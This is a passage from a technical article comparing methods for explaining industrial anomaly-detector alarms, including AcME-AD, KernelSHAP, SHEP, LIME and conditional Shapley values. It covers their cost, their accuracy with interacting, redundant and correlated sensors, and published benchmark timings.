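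The formulas also work poorly for readings outside a sensor's past range, which a new fault can easily produce. Suppose the alarm score is 0.60, and replacing one sensor's reading with any past value would lower it to between 0.44 and 0.48. That reading is clearly decisive, but none of the copies is anomalous, so Change and Distance to change are both zero. Ratio, which should be between 0 and 1, is 0.16/0.04 = 4, and the importance is 0.812. If the software capped Ratio at 1, the importance would fall to 0.212, about the same as the useless thermometer's. Adding the alarm reading itself to the list of quantiles avoids the problem. Delta is then 0.16, the other three sub-scores are 1, and the importance is 0.748.

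Another limitation of distance to change is that it uses quantiles instead of physical units. The previous maximum pressure and a pressure twice as high both count as quantile 1, so the distance between them is zero, even if bringing the pressure back down would take an hour.

### Why the scores do not add up

Unlike Shapley values, AcME-AD's importances don't add up to the difference between the anomaly score and a baseline score, so the operator can use them only to rank the sensors. They are also never negative, so they don't show whether a sensor's reading raised or lowered the score.

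Rescaling the importances would not restore efficiency, because the effects of changing single sensors do not add up when sensors interact. In the earlier model with score $2a + 4bc$, returning $a$, $b$ or $c$ to zero on its own lowers the alarm score by 2, 4 or 4, respectively. These drops add up to 10, but returning all three to zero lowers the score by only 6. The sum can also be too small. If either of two redundant sensors is enough to keep the score high, changing one has no effect, so both look unimportant.

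If the model has no interactions between sensors, the same scores give Shapley values with almost no extra computation. A sensor's Shapley value is then the alarm score minus the average score over that sensor's past values, and the scores at evenly spaced quantiles approximate that average. In the example with an importance of 0.627, the five scores average 0.504, so the Shapley value would be about 0.056.

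Dandolo and colleagues acknowledge that AcME cannot handle relations between features, and the AcME-AD paper also leaves interactions to future work. An engineer could partly account for interactions by changing two sensors at once. With 20 quantiles per sensor, testing all 1,326 pairs in the reference case means running the model on 530,400 rows, which takes 5.3 seconds. Testing only the ten pairs among the top five sensors takes 0.04 seconds, but it would miss two redundant sensors that both ranked low.

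Models that take a window of readings have a similar problem. If a sensor has been too high for ten samples in a row, changing one sample leaves the other nine too high, and the score may hardly change. Replacing the sensor's whole trace with traces from stored windows would make more sense. For the 44 devices in the water treatment testbed and 20 stored windows, that takes 880 model rows. But whole traces have no natural order from low to high, so Distance to change would need a new definition.

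### The what-if plot

The most useful output of AcME-AD may be its plot of anomaly scores. The plot lists the ten most important sensors and gives each one a row of bubbles. Each bubble's horizontal position shows the anomaly score with that sensor set to one quantile of its values, and its colour shows which quantile. A black line marks the alarm threshold, and a dashed red line the alarm's actual score. A larger bubble on the red line shows the sensor's actual reading by colour, so the operator can see whether it was unusually high or low.

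In the worked example, the plot would show that returning the sensor to its median clears the alarm but returning it to its 0.75 quantile does not. A Shapley value of 0.056 doesn't contain that information. A second plot shows one sensor in more detail, with a bar for each value. Zaccaria and colleagues leave this plot off by default because an operator in a hurry would have to look through one per sensor.

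The plot shows how the model responds, but the plant may respond differently. Lowering a temperature usually changes several other readings too, so some of the copies, like some background-filled rows, describe impossible states.

### Results on a chemical plant with a known fault

In their industrial study, Zaccaria and colleagues tested AcME-AD on 70 normal runs and three faulty runs of the Tennessee Eastman simulation, which has 52 features. In the faulty runs, the temperature of the cooling water entering the condenser varied at random. They chose this fault because earlier work had identified the feature responsible, a separator temperature called xmeas_11. Their detector was an isolation forest with an average precision of 0.77, the best of the models they trained.

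AcME-AD ranked xmeas_11 first or second for a considerable share of the anomalies, but overall xmeas_11 came second to xmeas_7, the reactor pressure. Zaccaria and colleagues suggest that the detector may be using a link shown in a causal graph of the plant, where reactor pressure influences xmeas_11 through only one other variable. But that link, from pressure to temperature, doesn't explain how a fault that starts at the condenser would disturb the reactor pressure. The influence would have to run in the other direction, which is plausible because the plant recycles gas from the separator to the reactor.

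They also report that AcME-AD and KernelSHAP gave very similar explanations. The two methods agreed on most of the leading features, and their summary charts share five named ones, including the reactor pressure. But xmeas_11, the feature that matters most for this fault, is missing from the KernelSHAP chart, presumably because it ranked high so rarely that it was grouped under "others". AcME-AD therefore did better at identifying the most important feature, although a single fault type is not much evidence.

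One alarm had a score of 0.506, just above the threshold, and a very high temperature reading, xmeas_11. Lowering that temperature would have made the row normal, but lowering it too far would have made it anomalous again. The only other feature that could clear the alarm was xmv_9, a steam valve. The what-if plot would show an operator a safe range for the temperature, while an attribution would show only that the temperature contributed to the alarm.

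### Results on packaging machines

The PIADE data are harder to judge because they have no labels. Zaccaria and colleagues used 2,725 hourly records from one packaging machine, with 162 features each. They computed feature rankings for several detectors and asked machine experts which ranking made the most sense. The experts chose the ranking from LODA, a lightweight detector designed for live data. Its top features were the number of alarms in the hour and the number of times the machine changed state, followed by specific alarms that the experts associated with known failures.

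Choosing a detector this way is sensible when there are no labels. But the experts picked LODA because they already agreed with its rankings, so those rankings are not evidence that AcME-AD explains alarms correctly. Experts who choose this way may also reject a detector that has found a real pattern they don't know about.

In one anomalous hour, changing any of four features could return the record to normal:

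- **The number of alarms.** It was in the highest quantile, and even a slight reduction was enough.
- **Repeated downtime.** The machine had gone from one period of downtime to another unusually often.
- **Alarm A_012.** This alarm is frequent when production is high, and the record would have been normal if there had been more of them.
- **Changes from idle to reduced performance.** The score did not rise or fall steadily with this count, so Zaccaria and colleagues concluded that it was no guide to corrective action.

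The first three agree with what the experts expected, but an operator can't adjust any of them directly. Silencing alarms would lower the first count without fixing the machine, and triggering A_012 more often would not raise production. The plot suggests that the machine was producing little and stopping often, but someone still has to find the cause.

### Measured times

Zaccaria and colleagues timed a single explanation on an ordinary desktop processor:

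| Data and detector | Explainer | Background rows | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee Eastman, isolation forest | AcME-AD | not applicable | 3.03 s |
| | KernelSHAP | 1,825 (5%) | 30.23 s |
| | KernelSHAP | 3,650 (10%) | 62.32 s |
| | KernelSHAP | 7,300 (20%) | 123.75 s |
| | KernelSHAP | 36,500 or 50% | 655.64 s |
| PIADE, LODA | AcME-AD | not applicable | 18.63 s |
| | KernelSHAP | 681 (25%) | 16.46 s |
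| | KernelSHAP | 1,362 (50%) | 33.21 s |
| | KernelSHAP | 2,043 (75%) | 49.58 s |
| | KernelSHAP | 2,725 (100%) | 65.64 s |

The study gives the background for the last Tennessee Eastman entry as both 36,500 rows and 50% of the data. These conflict, because the full data set has 36,500 rows and half would be 18,250. The other three KernelSHAP runs took about 17 milliseconds per background row. The last took 18 milliseconds per row if it used 36,500 rows and 36 if it used 18,250, so 36,500 fits better. However, according to the text, limited resources kept the study to at most half of the data.

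KernelSHAP was slightly faster than AcME-AD in one PIADE run because PIADE has three times as many features as the Tennessee Eastman data and far fewer rows to use as background.

### Does AcME-AD run as fast as it should?

In the industrial study, AcME-AD was only 10 times faster than KernelSHAP on the Tennessee Eastman data, although the number of model rows each method needs predicts a speedup of about 1,080 times. With 1,825 background rows, KernelSHAP needs about 3.9 million model rows and AcME-AD needs 3,640. These counts assume KernelSHAP's default of 2,152 coalitions and 70 quantiles for AcME-AD, as in one of the AcME-AD paper's experiments, because the industrial study doesn't give either number. With 20 quantiles, the predicted speedup would be nearly 3,800 times.

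At the speed KernelSHAP achieved, about 8 microseconds per row, the model could have evaluated AcME-AD's 3,640 rows in 0.03 seconds, so the other 3 seconds must be overhead. The total time per feature was 28 milliseconds in the AcME-AD paper's synthetic test, 42 on its satellite data, 58 on Tennessee Eastman and 115 on PIADE. The software probably calls the model separately for each feature, which adds a fixed delay each time. Looking up quantiles in the stored data may add to the overhead. An engineer could put all the copies in one batch and compute the quantiles in advance, which should bring the time much closer to the 0.01 seconds in the reference case.

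The comparison also depends on the large background sets. KernelSHAP's times were almost exactly proportional to the number of background rows, so it's easy to estimate how long it would have taken with 100:

| Data | AcME-AD, measured | KernelSHAP, scaled to 100 background rows | Background size at which they tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee Eastman | 3.0 s | 1.7 s | about 180 rows |
| Satellite | 1.5 s | 1.1 s | about 140 rows |
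| PIADE | 18.6 s | 2.4 s | about 770 rows |

With 100 background rows, KernelSHAP would have been faster in all three cases. Zaccaria and colleagues object that small background samples can make KernelSHAP unreliable, and cite tests on housing data in which its ranking changed with the sample size. If a plant needs thousands of background rows, AcME-AD is clearly faster.

The result also depends on the detector. In the earlier ExIFFI timing test on Tennessee Eastman data, AcME-AD would still have been about four times faster than KernelSHAP with 100 background rows. Anyone choosing between them should time both on the plant's own model, with the background size the plant would use.

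### The older speed claim for AcME

Dandolo and colleagues reported a larger difference on synthetic data with eight features, where AcME took 0.99 seconds and KernelSHAP took 242 seconds. But the two methods did different amounts of work to measure each feature's importance to the model as a whole. KernelSHAP explained all 200 data points and combined the results, while AcME started from a single row of average feature values and varied each feature across 50 quantiles.

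KernelSHAP therefore took about 1.2 seconds per explanation, not much longer than AcME's whole run. An operator with one alarm would hardly notice the difference. The 242-second figure applies to someone who wants a ranking for the whole model.

AcME's feature ranking scored 0.9998 out of 1 for accuracy, on a measure that gives most weight to the top positions. It put the five most important features in the right order but placed a feature with a small real effect last, behind two with no effect. The data came from a linear formula without interactions, which is the easiest case for a method that changes one feature at a time.

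In the paper's housing test, TreeSHAP took 4.8 seconds to explain a random forest and AcME took 0.41. If TreeSHAP explained all 506 houses, as a ranking for the whole model normally requires, it took about 9 milliseconds per house. AcME has to run the model on as many rows to explain one prediction as to explain the whole model, so for a single explanation TreeSHAP would be over 40 times faster and would give exact Shapley values. A plant whose detector is a tree model that TreeSHAP supports has little reason to use AcME for speed.

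### Other tests of AcME-AD

In the AcME-AD paper, Zaccaria and colleagues ran a synthetic test in which they knew which features made each point anomalous. They trained an isolation forest on 1,000 points with six features, four of which were noise. They then created 300 anomalies: 100 extreme in the first feature, 100 in the second, and 100 in both equally. AcME-AD and KernelSHAP both ranked the right feature first for most of the anomalies they explained.

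AcME-AD took 0.17 seconds per explanation and KernelSHAP took 0.39. Six features form only 64 coalitions, far fewer than KernelSHAP's default budget, so KernelSHAP can evaluate all of them and return exact Shapley values for its background data. With so few features, saving a fifth of a second doesn't justify using an approximation.

On the glass data, experts already knew that aluminium and barium distinguish headlamps from windows. AcME-AD, KernelSHAP and DIFFI all ranked one of these two elements first for most headlamp samples. The agreement is reassuring because DIFFI, unlike the other two methods, does not change any inputs.

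The satellite data have 36 features and about 6,400 rows. AcME-AD took 15 seconds to explain ten anomalies. KernelSHAP took 172 seconds with a quarter of the rows as background and 686 seconds with all of them. In a separate run with all the rows but a quarter of the default number of coalitions, KernelSHAP took 197 seconds, still 13 times as long as AcME-AD.

Zaccaria and colleagues also tested whether AcME-AD's top-ranked features were enough to detect anomalies. They trained 50 isolation forests on the top feature, 50 on the top two, and so on, then compared them with forests trained on randomly chosen features. The forests trained on the top-ranked features detected anomalies better on both the glass and satellite data, except when the satellite forests used only one feature. However, random choice is a weak baseline, and the test did not include KernelSHAP's ranking.

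The best set for the glass data was magnesium, calcium, sodium and the refractive index, without aluminium or barium. This may be consistent with the earlier result, because this test covered all the outliers and the earlier one covered only headlamps. A ranking for a whole data set can therefore leave out the features that explain a particular kind of anomaly.

Independent evidence is scarce. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (Cummins, Sommers and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 102 articles and found that SHAP was by far the most common method. It also covers AcME and a speed comparison with SHAP on data from roller coasters and compacting machines. That comparison comes from *Anomaly Detection for the Industrial Internet of Things* (Anello, Masiero and colleagues, 2022). Chiara Masiero and Gian Antonio Susto, who co-wrote that paper, also developed AcME and worked on ExIFFI.

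## Removing and adding sensors, and fitting local models

AcME tries many past values of each sensor. Masking is a simpler version of the same idea that replaces each sensor's reading once with a fixed baseline, such as the sensor's average, and records how far the anomaly score falls. That fall is the sensor's attribution, so it has a sign and the same units as the score, unlike an AcME-AD importance. In the reference case, the model scores 53 rows (the alarm row and one masked copy per sensor), which takes about half a millisecond.

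A single baseline value can misrepresent normal operation. If a valve reads 1 when open and 0 when closed, and it is open 60% of the time, its average reading is 0.6, a value that may never occur. An engineer can avoid this by replacing the reading with each of the 100 background values and averaging the scores, which takes 5,201 model rows and 52 milliseconds. The result is then one of the marginal contributions in Shapley's formula, the amount a sensor adds when it joins after all the others.

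### Averaging two contributions

SHEP, short for SHapley Estimated Explanation, adds a second measurement. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)*, designed it for models that diagnose machine faults from vibration. For sensor $i$ it computes

$$\text{SHEP}_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing)\bigr]$$

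The first bracket is the effect of removing the sensor from the alarm row, as above. The second is the effect of adding its alarm reading to background rows that are otherwise unchanged. SHEP averages a sensor's contributions when it joins last and when it joins first, and skips the positions in between.

Each half needs 5,200 filled rows in the reference case. Including the alarm row and the 100 background rows, the model evaluates 10,501 rows, which takes about 0.1 seconds. KernelSHAP with its default settings takes 20 times as long.

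On the earlier score, $2a + 4bc$, the average equals the Shapley values:

| Sensor | Removing it | Adding it | SHEP | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| b | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| c | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

SHEP also handles two redundant sensors, either of which is enough to keep the score high. Removing one has no effect, but adding one to normal data raises the score by the full amount, so SHEP gives each sensor half of that amount.

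### When SHEP equals the Shapley value

The reason is easiest to see in a decomposition that *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren, Hahn and Alcantara, 2022) uses to study SHAP's sampling. Any score is the baseline plus a term for each feature, each pair of features, each group of three, and so on. Game theorists call these terms Harsanyi dividends. A feature's Shapley value is its own term plus an equal share of the term for every larger group that includes it, so it gets half of each pair's term and a third of each triple's.

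Removing a sensor eliminates every term that includes it, while adding the sensor to background data brings in only its own term. The average of these two effects is therefore the sensor's own term plus half of every interaction that includes it, however many sensors are involved. Half is the correct share for an interaction between two sensors, so SHEP is exact whenever no interaction involves more than two.

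SHEP can differ from the Shapley value when three or more sensors interact. Suppose the score is $6abc$ and all three sensors go from 0 to 1. Removing any one sensor lowers the score by 6, while adding one alone has no effect. SHEP gives each sensor the average, 3, but its Shapley value is 2. This can also change how the sensors rank. If the score is $6abc + 2.5d$ and $d$ also goes from 0 to 1, SHEP ranks $d$ last with 2.5, while the Shapley value ranks it first.

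Safety systems often use two-out-of-three voting, which treats a condition as real when at least two of three duplicate sensors report it. Suppose a model has learned this rule, so its score rises from 0 to 1 when at least two sensors read high, and all three read high at the alarm. Removing one high reading leaves the score at 1 because two remain, and adding one high reading to normal data leaves it at 0. SHEP therefore gives each sensor zero, although together they caused the whole alarm and each has a Shapley value of 1/3.

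Comparing the sum of the SHEP values with $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, the sum of the exact Shapley values, gives a partial check. It needs no extra model rows, because SHEP has already computed both terms. In the voting example the SHEP values add up to 0 instead of 1, and for $6abc$ they add up to 9 instead of 6. Any gap shows that at least one interaction involves three or more sensors. A correct total is weaker evidence that there are no such interactions, because positive and negative errors can cancel.

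Explaining a classifier's weighted sum instead of its probability also helps here, because the conversion to a probability makes all the inputs interact.

### Other explainers at the same price

In the reference case, SHEP uses 104 coalitions besides the empty and full ones, 52 with one sensor present and 52 with one sensor missing. KernelSHAP gives these coalitions the highest weight. In a worked example with six features, Herren and colleagues found that KernelSHAP's regression already divides pairwise interactions correctly after the corresponding 12 coalitions.

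Fitting KernelSHAP's regression to only the 104 coalitions, which all have equal weight, gives each sensor its SHEP value plus an equal share of whatever is missing from the total. FastSHAP adds the same equal share as a correction. This takes almost no computation, so there is little reason to leave it out.

The correction can't recover a lost ranking, though. In a plant with 52 sensors, it would raise every sensor from 0 to 0.02, both the three voting sensors and the 49 that had nothing to do with the alarm.

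Another option is permutation sampling with a single joining order and its reverse. Like SHEP, it is exact when interactions involve at most two features. According to the documentation for SHAP's permutation explainer, such a pass takes two evaluations per feature plus two, each over all the background rows. In the reference case that is 10,600 model rows, almost the same as SHEP. *Shapley Values* also shows that if the sensors form groups that do not interact with each other, one pass gives the correct total for each group.

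The permutation method's errors differ from SHEP's. For $6abc$, whichever sensor comes between the other two in the order gets 0, and the other two get 3 each. An operator would see two of the three sensors at the top of the list and the third at the bottom, and another run could change which one is at the bottom. SHEP always gives the three sensors equal values. A second pass of the permutation method with a new order will often expose the problem, and further passes reduce the error, whereas SHEP has nothing further to sample once it has used all the background rows.

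*PolySHAP* (2026) is an option when there is time for more than one pass but not for a full KernelSHAP run. It adds interaction terms to KernelSHAP's regression, and in its experiments this gave more accurate Shapley estimates than KernelSHAP or permutation sampling. The paper also proves that KernelSHAP with paired coalitions gives the same answer as a regression with a term for every pair of features. Paired KernelSHAP therefore already has the pairwise accuracy of SHEP, and its estimates of larger interactions improve as it samples more coalitions.

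### Patches of vibration data

Chen and colleagues tested SHEP on neural networks that classify vibration records of 2,000 points each. A single point means little to an engineer, so they explain the record in another form, such as the strength of the vibration at each frequency. To change one frequency, the program replaces its strength with the value from a background record, converts the altered spectrum back into a vibration signal, and runs the unmodified network on that signal.

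To reduce the number of features, the method groups the spectrum's 1,001 values into patches of neighbouring values and treats each patch as one player, much as ShaTS groups a device's readings. Patches of three values leave 335 features, and patches of 48 leave 22. In the simulated data, which has 10,000 readings a second, these patches span 15 Hz and 240 Hz respectively. Larger patches still gave correct attributions, but with the largest, some contributions that were distinct at finer settings could no longer be separated.

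The simulated data had three classes: healthy, fault 1 and fault 2. Each class had its own vibration component, and all three shared a component that carried no information about the fault. The network classified 99.98% of the test records correctly. For a record with fault 2, removing frequencies identified the component that belongs to fault 2, and adding frequencies to background records identified the absence of the component that belongs to fault 1. SHEP and SHAP identified both, while masking identified only the fault 2 component.

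Chen and colleagues count this against masking, which is fair if the question is why the network chose fault 2 over fault 1. But a mechanic looking for the damage has more use for the frequency that is present, and masking finds that frequency in a small fraction of the time.

### How closely SHEP matches SHAP

The main measure in these tests is cosine similarity, which compares the proportions of two lists of attributions. It is 0 if the lists are orthogonal and 1 if one is a positive multiple of the other, so it does not detect errors of scale. In the $6abc$ example, SHEP's values of 3, 3 and 3 have a similarity of 1 with the correct values of 2, 2 and 2.

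Two of the data sets came from real machines. One is a public set of bearing recordings from Case Western Reserve University, with 119 records for each of four classes (healthy, and faults in the inner race, outer race and ball). The other is a private set from a helical gearbox, with 76 records each for healthy gears, wear, pitting and a cracked tooth. SHEP's similarity to SHAP was mostly above 0.8 on both, even with the smallest patches, and generally rose with patch size. Masking scored lower, and so did a related method that scales each feature up or down instead of replacing it. Similarities were lower for two-dimensional forms of the data, such as frequency against time, which have more features.

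These figures measure agreement with a rough SHAP estimate, which used only five joining orders, each with its reverse, and five background records per class. Some of the disagreement is probably noise in that estimate, so SHEP may agree with the exact Shapley values more closely than the figure of 0.8. It may also agree less closely, because five orders sample large interactions poorly. Running the reference with several hundred orders on a few dozen records would show which is true. Both networks classified every test record correctly, so the tests provide little evidence about the borderline diagnoses that operators are most likely to question.

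### Timings and the 0.2-second record

Chen and colleagues timed one explanation of a simulated record at each patch size. These are the results for the frequency spectrum:

| Values per patch | Features | Masking | SHEP | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 335 | 0.30 s | 11.55 s | 61.26 s |
| 6 | 168 | 0.12 s | 3.45 s | 18.21 s |
| 12 | 84 | 0.06 s | 1.58 s | 17.71 s |
| 24 | 43 | 0.03 s | 0.74 s | 17.81 s |
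| 48 | 22 | 0.02 s | 0.38 s | 18.17 s |

With the finest patches, SHEP was about five times faster than SHAP, as expected from the evaluation counts: SHAP went through five orders, and SHEP needs about as many evaluations as one order. With the coarsest patches, SHEP was 48 times faster, although the factor expected from the counts was still about five. SHAP's time hardly changed between 168 features and 22, which suggests a fixed overhead or a minimum number of evaluations in the software. The factor of five is therefore the better guide to the speedup at another plant.

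The paper presents SHEP as making real-time explanation feasible. Each simulated record lasts 0.2 seconds, and the shortest SHEP time at any setting was 0.23 seconds, for 12 features of another representation. On that computer, SHEP could not have kept up with a continuous signal, but it could have explained an occasional record. Every patch size in the table would meet a 30-second limit, but the two-dimensional forms would need coarser patches, because they took 130 and 162 seconds with the finest ones.

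Patch size and model speed therefore both determine whether the method is fast enough. SHEP's finest run on the spectrum required the model to score about 10,000 rows, averaging more than a millisecond per row. The reference model would score 10,000 rows in 0.1 seconds.

### LIME

LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the complicated one near the input in question. The name stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. For a row of sensor readings, the default settings in the documentation for LIME's software lead to this procedure:

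1. Divide each sensor's past readings into quartiles and note which quartile contains the alarm reading.
2. Draw 5,000 random rows from across the range of the training data and run the model on them.
3. For each row, mark every sensor with 1 if its value is in the same quartile as the alarm reading, and 0 if it is not.
4. Give rows that are closer to the alarm more weight.
5. Fit a weighted linear regression that uses at most ten sensors. Its coefficients are the attributions.

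The method uses ridge regression, which slightly penalises large coefficients. The ten-sensor limit leaves most sensors with no attribution, as KernelSHAP's default does.

The defaults are less local than the name suggests. A random reading falls in the alarm's quartile about a quarter of the time, so a typical row differs from the alarm in 39 of 52 sensors. If a row differs in $k$ sensors, its weight is

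$$\exp\left(-\frac{k}{2 \times 0.75^2 \times 52}\right)$$

because the default kernel width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. About 95% of the rows differ in 33 to 45 sensors, and their weights run only from 0.57 down to 0.46. With this many sensors, the weighting barely favours rows near the alarm.

Quartiles cause a second problem for alarms. A temperature far above anything on record is placed in the top quartile with a quarter of all normal readings, and the random rows include ordinary high temperatures but none as extreme. The regression then has almost no information about how the extreme reading affected the score. Engineers can turn the quartiles off and centre the random rows on the alarm, and probably should for anomaly detection.

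### How LIME differs from KernelSHAP

Both methods change the inputs, run the model and fit a weighted linear regression. Lundberg and Lee obtained KernelSHAP by working out which weights would make a LIME-style regression return Shapley values. The details differ in several ways:

| | KernelSHAP | LIME with default settings |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a sensor marked as present | The exact alarm reading | Any value in the same quartile |
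| Value of a sensor marked as absent | Each background value in turn, averaged | One random value from another quartile |
| Rows with the most weight | Nearly all sensors present, or nearly none | Those most like the alarm |
| Sum of the attributions | Alarm score minus the baseline | Unconstrained |

The formula $2a + 4bc$ illustrates the effect of LIME's weights. For simplicity, suppose LIME switches each sensor between its alarm value and its background value with equal probability, as its image explainer does with image segments. With the default kernel width and enough samples, the coefficients are 2 for $a$ and about 2.3 each for $b$ and $c$.

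A much narrower kernel gives nearly all the weight to rows with at most one sensor changed, and the coefficients approach 2, 4 and 4, the same values that masking gives. A very wide kernel weights all rows equally, and the coefficients approach 2, 2 and 2. These match the Shapley values in this example, but for $6abc$ the wide kernel gives each sensor 1.5 instead of 2. So the way LIME divides an interaction depends on the kernel width, which few users will have chosen deliberately.

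### What LIME costs

LIME doesn't multiply its samples by a number of background rows, so the default is 5,000 model rows for any number of sensors:

| Explainer | Model rows in the reference case | Time | Exact if interactions involve at most two sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking, one baseline | 53 | 0.5 ms | No |
| AcME-AD, 20 quantiles | 1,040 | 10 ms | No |
| LIME, default | 5,000 | 50 ms | No |
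| SHEP | 10,501 | 105 ms | Yes |
| One order and its reverse | 10,600 | 106 ms | Yes |

LIME's attributions also vary between runs because its rows are random, so a plant may need more than 5,000 rows, but 20,000 would take only 0.2 seconds.

Published timings disagree about whether LIME is faster than SHAP. A recent paper, *An Explainable Attention-Enhanced Deep Learning Model for Memory-Forensic Malware Detection*, compares the two on a detector that looks for malware in computer memory. LIME took 0.354 seconds per sample and SHAP took 0.080, so LIME took about 4.4 times as long. The two methods shared seven of their top eight features.

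In contrast, *Comparing machine learning classifier models in discriminating cognitively unimpaired older adults* found LIME faster than KernelSHAP for some models. On clinical data, LIME averaged 0.09 seconds per explanation and KernelSHAP 19.94. For tree models, the study used TreeSHAP, which took less than 0.01 seconds, while LIME took 0.07. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) also found LIME far slower than TreeSHAP on a boosted-tree model. LIME's speed advantage is therefore over KernelSHAP with a large sampling budget.

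LIME's running time on plant sensors can be estimated from a KernelSHAP run. Oswal, Shinde and Murli (2025), in *Unveiling anomalies in industrial control systems*, used KernelSHAP with about 9,400 coalitions and 100 background rows to explain attacks on the SWaT water treatment testbed. Each explanation took about 40 seconds on an Nvidia A100 data-centre graphics card. They describe this as 9,400 model evaluations, but if each coalition ran against all 100 background rows, the model scored 940,000 rows at about 43 microseconds each.

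At that speed, LIME's 5,000 rows would take 0.2 seconds. SHEP would take about 5 seconds, because the model's input has 612 features, from a window of 12 samples from 51 sensors and actuators. LIME's default explanation would list at most ten of these features, and several could be readings from the same sensor a second or two apart.

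## Checking whether the explanation names the right sensors

An explainer can agree closely with SHAP and still send an operator to the wrong sensor. Agreement is how similar an explainer's attributions are to SHAP's, such as SHEP's similarity of 0.8 on machine vibration data. Localisation accuracy is how often the top-ranked sensor or subsystem is the one known to be at fault. For example, Franco de la Peña and colleagues reported that ShaTS identified the correct device in 13 or 14 of 21 attacks.

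An engineer can test whether a faster explainer agrees with SHAP without knowing which faults caused the alarms. The engineer can run SHAP with a large compute budget on a few dozen past alarms and count how many of SHAP's top five sensors the faster explainer also lists. Both explainers need the same background data, or differences in the data will also affect the count.

Testing whether an explanation names the right sensors requires alarms with a known cause, and the easiest way to get them is to inject faults into recorded data. In *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026) altered blast furnace readings in six ways: spikes, a constant shift, noise, slow drift, a dropout to zero and clipping at a limit. With injected faults, however, the other sensors keep their recorded values, while in a real plant the control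 system would react. A process simulator calculates that reaction. Real pumps and tanks respond on a testbed such as SWaT, where staff carry out labelled attacks, but only a few dozen are available.

Engineers who have no data from known faults often use a deletion test. They replace the top-ranked sensors' readings with normal values, one after another, and record how quickly the anomaly score falls. This tests whether the attributions describe the model, but not whether they identify the fault.

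### Redundant sensors

Suppose two sensors, $b$ and $c$, measure the same temperature, and the model's score is $4\max(b, c)$. Both normally read 0, and both read 1 at the alarm. Resetting either sensor to 0 leaves the score at 4 because the other still reads 1. Masking therefore gives both sensors an attribution of 0, and so does any other method that only changes one sensor of the alarm row at a time.

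Shapley values also include the cases in which the other sensor is absent. Sensor $b$ adds 4 when it joins first and nothing when it joins second, so its attribution is the average, 2. Sensor $c$ also gets 2. SHEP gives the same attributions.

Adding a minor sensor $a$ makes the score $a + 4\max(b, c)$ and the alarm score 5. Masking ranks $a$ first, with a value of 1, so an operator who follows that list starts with the least important of the three sensors. A deletion test that stops after one sensor would not reveal the mistake, because deleting $a$ lowers the score to 4, while deleting $b$, which is joint first by Shapley value, leaves it at 5. The Shapley ranking does better only after the second deletion, when the score is 1, compared with 4 under the masking ranking. A deletion test should therefore continue well past the first sensor.

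### Readings the plant never produces

SHAP also has a weakness when sensors are correlated. Suppose $b$ is the flow in a pipe and $c$ is the pressure. In normal operation, both are low half the time and both are high the other half. The model's score is $a + 6b(1-c)$, where the second term is meant to detect a burst pipe, which has high flow and low pressure. At the alarm, sensor $a$ has gone from 0 to 1, while flow and pressure are both high, which is normal.

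The second term is zero at the alarm and in every background row, so $a$ accounts for the whole score of 1. But when SHAP keeps only the flow at its alarm value, it fills in the pressure from the background rows. Half of the resulting rows have high flow and low pressure, and each of those scores 6, so the coalition is worth 3 instead of 0. The attributions are 1 for $a$, 1.5 for the flow and −1.5 for the pressure, which puts a healthy flow sensor at the top of the list. Sampling more coalitions won't help, because these are the exact Shapley values.

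Researchers call this kind of background filling *marginal replacement*. *Conditional replacement*, which follows Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP, uses only values that occur together with the readings we keep. In the example, it fills in the pressure from rows where the flow was also high, so the pressure is high too and the burst-pipe term stays at zero. If $a$ is unrelated to the other two sensors, the attributions become 1, 0 and 0.

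For the effect of replacing one sensor, Mishra and colleagues prove a limit on how far the two methods can differ:

$$|\phi^{\text{cond}} - \phi^{\text{marg}}| \le L \cdot W_1$$

Here $L$ is the steepest rate at which the score can change with that sensor's readings, and $W_1$ is the distance between the conditional and marginal distributions of those readings. The gap is zero when the sensor is independent of the rest. It can be large when the sensors are strongly correlated and the model reacts sharply, as a good fault detector may well. This limit doesn't determine which answer is better. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) finds undesirable effects in both answers when features are correlated, and it too bases the choice on whether the question is about the model or the data, though an operator wants to know about both.

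### What conditional replacement costs

Marginal replacement can use the same 100 background rows for every coalition, but conditional replacement needs a different distribution for each one because each coalition keeps a different set of readings. *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer* (2025) estimates a separate model for each of the 2,097,152 coalitions of 21 features. Computing the coefficients took at most 2.5 minutes, which is possible only because the models are linear. An iterative method in the R package shapr used only 200 coalitions, so it was much faster, and its accuracy was comparable.

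*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) reports an experiment in which explaining 250 rows took between 3 seconds and more than two hours of processor time, depending on the estimator. The fastest methods fitted a simple regression for each coalition, and the slowest trained a boosted-tree model to cover all coalitions. A method that assumes Gaussian data took 36 minutes, while treating the features as independent took 37. Conditional replacement is therefore not always slower than independent replacement, but someone has to choose an estimator that suits the plant's data and check it.

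Mishra and colleagues use an approximation that takes less computation. For each sensor, they search the stored normal windows for the three that best match the alarm window on all the other sensors. They replace the sensor's trace in the alarm window with its trace from each of these three in turn, and average the fall in the score. Comparing a window of 50 steps and 51 sensors with 50,000 stored windows takes about 128 million number comparisons per search. Compressing each window to eight numbers with a neural network reduces this to 400,000.

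This method changes one sensor at a time, so it still handles redundant sensors badly, and conditioning makes the problem worse. Suppose the score is $2b + 2c$ and the two sensors always agree in normal operation. When $c$ is high, $b$ is also high in the matching windows, so replacing $b$ changes nothing, and the same is true of replacing $c$. Both sensors get 0, even though the model has no interaction and ordinary masking would have given each 2. Handling both correlated and redundant sensors requires conditional replacement with the Shapley average, the combination that needs the most computation.

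### Labelled attacks and the timing of the explanation

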